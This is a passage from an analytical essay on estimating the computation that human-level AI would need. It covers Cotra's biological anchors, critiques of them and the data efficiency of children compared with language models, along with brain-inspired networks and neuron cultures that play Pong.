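Training an AI takes far less computing than evolution did, even if we count the work of the people who wrote the training text. Suppose a model trains on 10^13 tokens, a realistic number, and each took its writer one second to write. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the writers' brains did 10^28 FLOP of work, which is 20 times what Grok 4's training took but only a ten-trillionth of the evolution figure. This leaves out the writers' education and the evolution of their brains, but engineers will always be able to draw on both. If we count evolution's work toward every machine that people build,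 the total no longer measures how much more computing anyone has to do.

Researchers also run many experiments before the final training run to find a good model. Epoch has estimated that these experiments took up most of the computing OpenAI used for research in 2024. Counting them would make the totals several times larger, which matters for the comparison with a lifetime but hardly at all for the comparison with evolution.

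### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejects the whole approach because machines use resources differently from brains. A brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. People see that this is absurd because they know how differently neurons and transistors use energy. Yudkowsky thinks comparing their computation is just as bad, and looks reasonable only because nobody knows how brains use computation or how the first human-level AI will use it.

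He also argues that such estimates are more likely to be too high than too low, because as knowledge accumulates, people tend to find ways to do the same thing with less computation. He says that when he first saw an earlier estimate based on evolution, in about 2006, he thought its figure of about 10^43 operations was absurdly high. Repeating evolution appealed to people because they could imagine it working without knowing how to design a mind, and he expected researchers to find a better method.

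Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, gives the main reply in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). If a wasteful method would work with a known amount of computing, then by the time people can afford that much, someone will probably have succeeded with that method or a cheaper one. The anchors therefore give a rough upper bound, and finding better methods would not make that bound wrong.

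This works only if the wasteful method would succeed. Yudkowsky suspected that scaling up GPT-3's design would stop bringing improvements not far beyond GPT-3's level. Later models have gone far beyond that level, which counts against his suspicion, but companies also changed their training methods, so the improvement didn't come from scale alone.

Carl Shulman, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay, defended the focus on computing for a different reason. The computing available for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few, so he thinks growth in computing explains more of the progress. Paul Christiano added that a program with modern software could have won the 1995 computer chess championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by much more than a factor of 1,000. But the old software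 could hardly have reached the 2015 standard of play on any computer, so by that measure software matters more.

Yudkowsky's objection counts against lower bounds too, because he thinks the first human-level AI could use either more or less computation than a brain.

Byrnes argues in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) that the lifetime figure could even be too high. If the brain's learning method is fundamentally different from deep learning and researchers eventually work it out, he thinks training might plausibly cost under $10 million. Cotra multiplies the lifetime figure by a thousand to account for machines being less efficient than brains. Byrnes thinks this counts the inefficiency twice, because Carlsmith's estimate already gives the number of computer operations needed to do the brain's work.

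As in his gaming-PC estimate, Byrnes expects further savings from programming the brain's method directly. For example, a ring of 30 neurons can produce a steady rhythm by passing activity in a circle, and a programmer could replace it with one line of code, y = sin(ωt + φ). But he doesn't argue for his starting assumptions.

### How Cotra's forecast turned out

Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reviews how her assumptions held up after nearly six years. She had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in computing prices fairly well. Models had also kept improving smoothly with scale, as she expected. Her main mistake was to underestimate algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She assumed algorithms would become about 1.3 times as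 efficient each year, while Epoch's data suggested about 3 times.

Forecasters combine the growth in computing and the growth in efficiency into a measure called effective compute. According to Alexander, Cotra's assumptions implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first rate would multiply effective compute by about 600, and the second by about 140,000.

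Cotra based her assumption about algorithms mainly on one study, in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. She used a halving time of two to three years for transformative AI because she expected slower progress on a goal that nobody could yet measure and work on directly. Alexander says later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

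Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience behind each piece of feedback in training. Alexander confuses it with the horizon measured by the testing organisation METR, which is the length of the tasks that a finished model can complete. He thinks the record also rules out her short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds, and many that take hours, without being transformative. But developers train language models largely to predict the next token, which is about as short a horizon, in her sense, as possible. If such models can do work that takes people hours, that is some evidence that long tasks don't always need long-horizon training.

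Alexander also writes that no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared. The main candidate is the practice, common since about 2024, of letting a model reason at length before it answers. Alexander considers this too small a change to count. The argument for counting it is that models improved quickly without the usual growth in training compute. On the estimates above, GPT-4 used nearly 70 times as much as GPT-3, but GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4. Developers had found that they could get better results by using more compute for each answer. A minimum for training compute is therefore of little use unless it also limits how much compute the model can use when it runs.

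### Kidneys, leaves and graphics chips

Cotra also had to judge how AI methods compared with the brain's. She drew on Christiano's brief survey of inventions and their natural counterparts, which found that inventions typically cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make and use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy. A dialysis machine, for example, costs very roughly 10,000 times as much to make as a kidney. Some inventions do better than nature. Solar panels, for instance, capture more of the energy in sunlight than leaves do.

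Alexander's *Open Thread 422* (2026) highlights a problem that a reader, David Schneider-Joseph, found in these comparisons. By his account, Cotra used them, along with the efficiency of a graphics chip called the V100, to estimate that machines were about 300 times worse than the brain, give or take a factor of ten. But kidneys and leaves have almost nothing to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, so the same comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

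This is a serious problem for a model in which algorithms improve every year. If someone had made the same comparisons in 2000 and applied Cotra's rate of progress, with requirements halving every two and a half years, there would have been eight halvings by 2020. The resulting estimate for 2020 would have been 256 times lower than Cotra's, which starts in 2020. If requirements had instead fallen threefold a year, it would have been more than three billion times lower. The two starting dates give estimates that can't both be right, and the comparisons provide no reason to prefer one date to the other.

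The examples are also hard to compare fairly. A kidney grows from a few cells and repairs itself for decades, and a leaf has to build itself from air, water and minerals. A solar panel doesn't have to grow or repair itself, which may be part of why it converts sunlight into usable energy more efficiently than a leaf. If growing and staying alive limit brains in the same way, we can learn little about how efficiently a machine could think from how efficiently brains do those things.

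### Why algorithmic progress tells against a fixed minimum

The compute needed to train a model for a given task keeps falling, so, like running compute, it can't yet be at its minimum. The rate of decline is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a fall of about 1.8- to 5-fold a year. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and estimated a fall of something like 16- to 60-fold a year, in what he called a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes.

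These rates have very different consequences. For each rate, the table shows how much computation it would take, after three years, to match a model that originally took 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as GPT-4 did.

| Improvement per year | FLOP needed three years later | Human lifetimes at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold (Cotra's assumption) | 9 × 10^24 | 9 |
| 3-fold | 7 × 10^23 | 0.7 |
| 16-fold | 5 × 10^21 | 0.005 |
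| 60-fold | 9 × 10^19 | 0.0001 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, while Scher also included later stages. He measured how little computing power developers need to match an ability that some model already has, and matching an ability is usually easier than reaching it first.

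Microsoft's Phi-4, released in December 2024, is a good example of catching up. It scored about as well as the original GPT-4 on several standard tests. It has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the total was

6 × 1.4 × 10^10 × 10^13 ≈ 8 × 10^23 FLOP

or about a twenty-fourth of GPT-4's. But Microsoft trained it partly on text that larger models had written, and this figure leaves out the computing that went into those models. Developers also know which tests other people will use to judge a model, so similar scores may exaggerate how similar two models are.

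Progress may also depend on model size. When Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested many of the improvements made since 2012 in small models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, although earlier estimates for the whole period were around 22,000-fold. Most of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older type of network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and that advantage grows with the amount of computing used. An average rate of progress for large models may therefore greatly overstate how fast small ones are improving.

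In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, Mark Xu similarly suggested that each method has a range in which more computing helps, and that new methods mainly extend this range. We can calculate how many times more efficient a new method is only within the old method's range, because beyond it the old method may never reach the required level.

None of these trends can continue indefinitely. If the computation needed to match GPT-4 kept falling threefold a year, it would reach a single operation after 53 years, which is impossible. There must be a minimum, but nobody knows what it is, and we can't infer it from the rate of past progress. The trends do show that the first system to do something has usually used far more computation than the minimum. GPT-4 took 20 lifetimes of computation to train, but Phi-4 suggests that less than one was enough for many of the same abilities.

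### Evolution as a search

Natural selection can be seen as a search that used 10^41 FLOP to find designs that work. Engineers trying to build intelligence might need much less, because natural selection favoured whatever helped animals leave descendants, which was often a better immune system, a harder shell or more eggs rather than greater intelligence.

Evolution also gets very little information from each animal. By Cotra's figures, a worm that lives for three weeks performs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP, and selection responds only to how many offspring it leaves. The number of offspring depends partly on luck, since even a well-designed worm can die when its puddle dries up. When engineers train a network, they can calculate from every batch of examples which way to adjust every parameter. Cotra adds that engineers can also save computation by using much smaller populations than nature does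 and by designing cleaner tests of the abilities they want. She points out that AlphaStar could beat most people at StarCraft, though its entire training used less computation than all the world's animals did in one second of evolution.

Cotra's total may also be too low. It leaves out the chemical signalling that came before neurons, and for very simple animals it might take more computing to simulate their DNA than their nervous systems. It also leaves out the animals' environment. Anyone who wanted to repeat evolution on a computer would have to simulate enough of the weather, predators and food for intelligence to be useful.

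A further reason is that we can see only a search that succeeded. Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one in a trillion suitable planets. Anyone who wonders about it must live on one of the lucky ones, and will find that evolution produced intelligence there. They would find the same if it happened on every suitable planet. So the fact that evolution succeeded on Earth doesn't by itself tell us that it was likely to. If the odds were one in a trillion, a search that couldn't count on luck would cost about a trillion times as much:

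10^41 × 10^12 = 10^53 FLOP

How much this weakens the argument from evolution depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Some philosophers hold that our existence favours theories on which there are more observers. On that view, we should expect intelligence to evolve fairly easily, because that would produce far more observers, and most of the problem disappears. Others reject this rule, partly because it seems to let people draw large conclusions about the universe without observing it.

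Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence in Earth's history. Octopuses and crows evolved their problem-solving abilities independently of our ancestors. Humans would have existed to ask the question even if those animals hadn't, so their abilities are better evidence than ours that evolution can produce such intelligence without extraordinary luck. But neither has developed anything like human language or science, so they can't show that the last steps to human intelligence were easy.

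The timing of those last steps suggests that the change from an ape's brain to a human one was not the hardest part. In a model that goes back to the physicist Brandon Carter, a very improbable step usually takes up a substantial part of the time available, even on planets where it happens. Life has existed on Earth for about 4 billion years, but our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees only 6 or 7 million years ago, which is a short time for a nearly impossible step. Earlier steps, such as the origin of life or of complex cells, may still have required great luck, but engineers don't have to repeat either of these to build an intelligent machine.

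## Where brains still do better, and whether copying biological detail helps

The most capable language models train on far more language than anyone could hear or read in a lifetime. Children learn to talk from much less, which is some of the best remaining evidence that brains have something machines lack. This supports the complexity view only if that something is biological detail. Someone also has to show that AI can't do without that detail, as Kokotajlo argues about traits of brains in general.

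### What a child hears and what a model reads

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, and about 100,000 in places where adults don't talk to children much. That comes to between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. A 20-year-old who also reads two or three books a week might have heard or read 400 million.

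Alibaba trained its Qwen3 language models, released in 2025, on about 36 trillion tokens, or about 28 trillion words at 1.3 tokens per word. That is nearly 500,000 times as many words as a five-year-old in a talkative family has heard, and 70,000 times as many as the keen reader has encountered.

These ratios overstate the gap in learning ability, because Qwen3's training text covers more than 100 languages, computer code and a great deal of science, and no child learns all of that. A fairer measure is how much text a machine needs to learn what a child learns. Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM challenge to train language models on no more than 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track.

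The challenge's main grammar test, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best entries. A model called GPT-BERT scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent on 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90 percent, and their combined judgments score 96 percent.

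*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that Pythia-410m, an ordinary language model trained on about 300 billion tokens, scored 80.5 percent. GPT-BERT did as well with about 1/23,000 as much text. The scoring methods may differ, and GPT-BERT has an advantage on such tests because it can use the words on both sides of a missing word. Even so, engineers seem to have removed most of the brain's advantage in basic grammar by changing how the model trains, without copying anything from inside a neuron.

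Rarer constructions are harder for small language models. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can" and leave "is" where it is. According to Bazin and colleagues, small models do hardly better than chance at forming such questions, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million doesn't help. By about age five, after hearing roughly 50 million words, children process sentences much as adults do. The models also go through their training text repeatedly, often ten times, whereas a child hears each sentence once.

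The 2026 results show a similar pattern. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75 percent in the 100-million-word track as of early May. That is below GPT-BERT's 86, perhaps partly because the 2024 contest didn't limit rereading. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), Yang, Zhu and colleagues list ten leading public entries in the smaller track on 8 September, including two of their own. The ten entries scored between 67 and 73 percent on BLiMP, and between 36 and 41 percent on everyday physical common sense, where guessing would get 37.5. *Baby Scale* (2026) found that models trained on transcripts of what individual children heard also did better at grammar than at meaning and world knowledge.

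Small models also lack large models' ability to pick up a new task from instructions or a few examples in a prompt. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, concluded that the contest's models had been trained on too little text for this to work reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 30 to 60 times Frank's upper estimate for a five-year-old. Children who have heard far less language can learn the rules of a new board game.

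### Children learn faster as they go

Children also become better at learning words. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to

age^κ

If κ is 1, each month of experience counts as much as the one before, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. Frank estimated that κ is between 10.6 and 13.3. Even at 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" a day after hearing it a few times at the zoo.

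Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words from transcripts of speech to children. The models' κ stayed close to 1, so their learning didn't speed up.

The difference has at least two possible explanations. Children's memory and processing speed improve as their brains mature, and children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words. Only the first has much to do with biology, and Frank's data can't separate their effects. His evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, which also reflect how well a child can pronounce words. The models he tested were also small, so the result doesn't rule out acceleration in models that can learn from a prompt.

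### Four explanations of the gap

Researchers have proposed several explanations of why children need less data, and more than one may be right.

| Explanation | What a machine would need | Would it need a neuron's detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution gave babies a head start | Better initial wiring or weights | No |
| Children have senses and people to talk to | Images, sound, touch and conversation | No |
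| The brain is a very large network trained on little data | More parameters and more computing | No |
| The brain has a better learning rule | That rule, or one as good | Only if no simpler rule works as well |

The first explanation is hard to test on children, because nobody can raise one without evolved structure. The genomic bottleneck limits the amount of this structure, and engineers could copy the structure into a machine once they knew what it was. Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM's results don't show that grammar can be learned without innate knowledge of language, but the results don't show that such knowledge is necessary either.

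Counting words leaves out most of what a child sees, hears and touches, but so far adding images has not helped small language models. No entry in BabyLM's image-and-text track beat the organisers' own models in 2024, and the only entry in 2025 scored lower too. The organisers suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied held the models back. Blind children learn to talk, so vision can't be essential. Conversation with a larger "teacher" model hasn't helped either, as models in that track generally scored lower than those trained without it. But a language model correcting another one's sentences is a poor substitute for a parent who can see what a child is looking at.

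Children may need less text than language models partly because their brains have far more connections for each word they hear. A brain has more than a million synapses for every word a five-year-old has heard, although most of those synapses have other functions. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters had over 100 words of training text for each parameter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) estimates how much text a developer could save by using larger networks, training on the same text repeatedly, guarding more strongly against memorisation and averaging the predictions of several models. With 200 million tokens and no limit on computing, the best combination needed 5.17 times less data than a standard method. If that estimate is right, network size can explain some of the gap between children and models, but a fivefold saving is small compared with a gap of tens of thousands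 of times.

That leaves a better learning rule, which Byrnes expects researchers to find and write directly as a program. This is the only place where biological detail could be necessary. If the brain's rule depends on many interacting molecules, and every simpler rule learns much more slowly, then a machine would need a similarly intricate rule to match a child's data efficiency. A machine with a simpler rule could still reach the same abilities with more data.

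Speech to children doesn't seem to contain anything special that makes language easier to learn. Bazin and colleagues report that one small model got the same score on BLiMP, a grammar test, whether it trained on 4.3 million words of transcribed speech to children or on the same amount of Wikipedia text.

### Learning without forgetting

People keep learning throughout life. When an ordinary network trains on a new task, changes to its weights can ruin what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Developers reduce this by mixing old examples with new ones, and they usually keep a language model's weights fixed after release. The model can still use new information in its prompt or look up notes it has saved, though reading notes about a skill may not be as good as having practised it.

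Yang and colleagues measured forgetting directly in a small BabyLM model. They trained it further to make more use of earlier context while penalising changes to its predictions on ordinary text. Both runs of this method beat ordinary continued training. The better one raised the overall score from 42.02 to 42.25, a small gain that came from the choice of training targets. In separate experiments, they found that a model could recover its score on familiar items and still fail to apply the same skill to new ones, so simple tests can miss some forgetting.

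Some synapses become harder to change after an animal learns something. In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind imitated this in an artificial neural network. They gave each weight one extra number, which recorded its importance to earlier tasks, and slowed changes to the important weights. The network could then learn several video games in turn with less forgetting, even though they had not copied the elaborate molecular machinery that stabilises a synapse.

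### Physical skill

Machines have beaten people at some physical tasks. In 2023 Swift, an autonomous drone from the University of Zurich, won 15 of 25 races against three champion pilots. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that its table-tennis robot had won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner but no advanced player. Robots may well have improved since, so these results don't measure the current gap between robots and people.

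Both tasks have fixed rules and allow practice in simulation. Cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen is hard to simulate because the robot has to handle soft, slippery and hidden objects. There is also no record of human movement and touch comparable to the text on the web. A robot's failures could therefore come from its hands, sensors or training data, so they are weak evidence about how complex its artificial brain needs to be. Comparing several types of network on the same robot, with the same practice, would give better evidence.

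### Networks with dendrites and spikes

In *Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (2024), Chavlis and Poirazi built networks whose units loosely resemble neurons with dendrites. Each "dendrite" adds up its inputs, transforms the total and passes the result to only one cell body. In the best versions, each dendrite also receives input from only part of the image, as cells in the visual cortex do.

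They compared these networks with standard ones in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The table shows the highest accuracy for each type, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Standard network | Best dendritic network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| Pictures of clothing | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Japanese characters | 91.6% | 91.9% |
| Handwritten letters and digits | 83.4% | 84.1% |
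| Photographs in ten categories | 49.1% | 60.1% |

The accuracy gains are small except on photographs, but dendritic networks that received only part of each picture matched the standard network's best accuracy with 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters.

But the standard network is a weak baseline. Convolutional networks, which engineers normally use for pictures, have scored above 95 percent on the same photographs for years. Chavlis and Poirazi also tried randomly wired networks with equally few connections. When these networks received the same parts of the picture as the dendritic networks, the dendritic networks' advantage shrank but did not disappear. Much of the benefit therefore comes from leaving out connections and looking at small patches. This wiring idea comes from biology, but using it doesn't require copying ion channels or proteins. The results come from one laboratory and from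 small image tasks, so other groups would need to repeat them on harder problems.

The units in spiking networks send pulses at particular times, as neurons do, instead of passing on numbers. In ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, a spiking network called Spikformer scored 74.8 percent in 2022 with 66 million parameters. A later design by Man Yao and colleagues scored 80.0 percent in 2024 with 55 million. An ordinary network called DeiT-S had scored 79.8 percent by 2021 with 22 million. The later spiking network therefore matched DeiT-S on this test, but needed more than twice as many parameters. Supporters of spiking networks mostly hope to save energy by running them on specialised chips, rather than to make them learn better.

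### Living neurons that play Pong

Some researchers use real neurons instead of imitating them. In DishBrain, a system from the company Cortical Labs, human or mouse neurons grow on a grid of electrodes connected to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses at eight points signal the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' activity moves the paddle.

*Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency* (Khajehnejad, Razi and colleagues, 2024) compared such cultures with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error from rewards. The study used 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells. Each algorithm played 70 rounds, roughly as many as a culture plays in 20 minutes.

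The cultures averaged significantly more hits per rally in the last fifteen minutes than in the first five. None of the algorithms improved significantly on this measure, whether they received the whole picture or only the ball's position. In the last fifteen minutes, the cultures also got more hits than any of the three algorithms.

The cultures compare less well on other measures. In one version of the test, the human cells got significantly fewer hits than two of the algorithms in the first five minutes, so they had more room to improve. In another version, an algorithm called A2C ended with more long rallies than the human cells. Statistical significance also depends on the number of sessions, and it doesn't measure how well the cultures played.

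Twenty minutes is very little time for these algorithms. In 2015, one of them, DQN, played Atari Pong better than a human tester after the equivalent of about 38 days of play. All three date from 2017 or earlier, and newer algorithms learn much faster. EfficientZero, published in 2021, scored above the human level on a typical Atari game after two hours of play. Comparing the cultures with algorithms designed to learn from little experience would be a harder test for the cultures.

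Several of the researchers work for Cortical Labs, so independent replication would be especially valuable. The experiment also can't show why the cultures learned. Each dish holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the cultures' advantage might come from the number of cells, from how each cell changes its synapses, or from how the game gives them feedback. Researchers could test the role of cellular detail by blocking particular molecular mechanisms and seeing which ones the cultures need in order to improve.

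### A test at large scale

If intelligence required the detail inside neurons, adding that detail should help more as tasks get harder and networks get larger, and the strongest AI systems should be becoming more like brains.

There is little sign that copying biological detail helps. The strongest systems whose designs are public still use simple units. Mistral Large 4 uses its experts selectively, which resembles the brain's sparse activity, but the experts consist of ordinary artificial neurons. The BabyLM challenge should favour brain-like methods more than most contests, because it rewards learning from little data. Charpentier and colleagues found that the best entries in 2025 changed the training objective or the network's overall design. The most popular approach, presenting easier text first as a rough imitation of childhood, was not among the most effective.

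People who think biological detail is unnecessary can point out that AI has kept improving without it, and that the biological ideas that did help were simple, such as looking at small patches of a picture. They see the data gap as an engineering problem, and GPT-BERT's grammar scores as evidence of how quickly a better training method can reduce part of it.

People who think biological detail helps can reply that nobody has tried the right detail at the right scale. Chavlis and Poirazi trained their dendritic networks with the same method as standard networks, so the experiment left out whatever is special about how neurons learn. Biological features may also work only in combination, just as a neuron's ion channels have to suit each other. Cannell's argument about tables full of zeros suggests that today's graphics chips run irregular, brain-like wiring inefficiently, so companies might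 avoid a good design because it is slow on the hardware they own.

Hardware may explain why simple networks are popular, so their popularity doesn't prove they are best. But it doesn't explain poor results in contests such as BabyLM, where the models are small enough to be practical even when they run inefficiently. There has also been at least one large-scale attempt. In 2025, researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a pair of spiking language models with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters, and reported performance comparable to ordinary open models. They started from the weights of an ordinary model, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether spikes help a network learn.

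A fair trial would train two networks from scratch, one with the biological feature and one without, on the same text and with the same computing budget, and repeat this at several sizes. An advantage that grew with size would be good evidence that the feature is useful. It would be evidence that the feature is necessary only if the simpler networks also stopped improving short of human ability, however much data and computing they received. A network of simple units that learned what a five-year-old knows about language from a single pass through 50 million words would show that a child's data efficiency doesn't require a neuron's detail.
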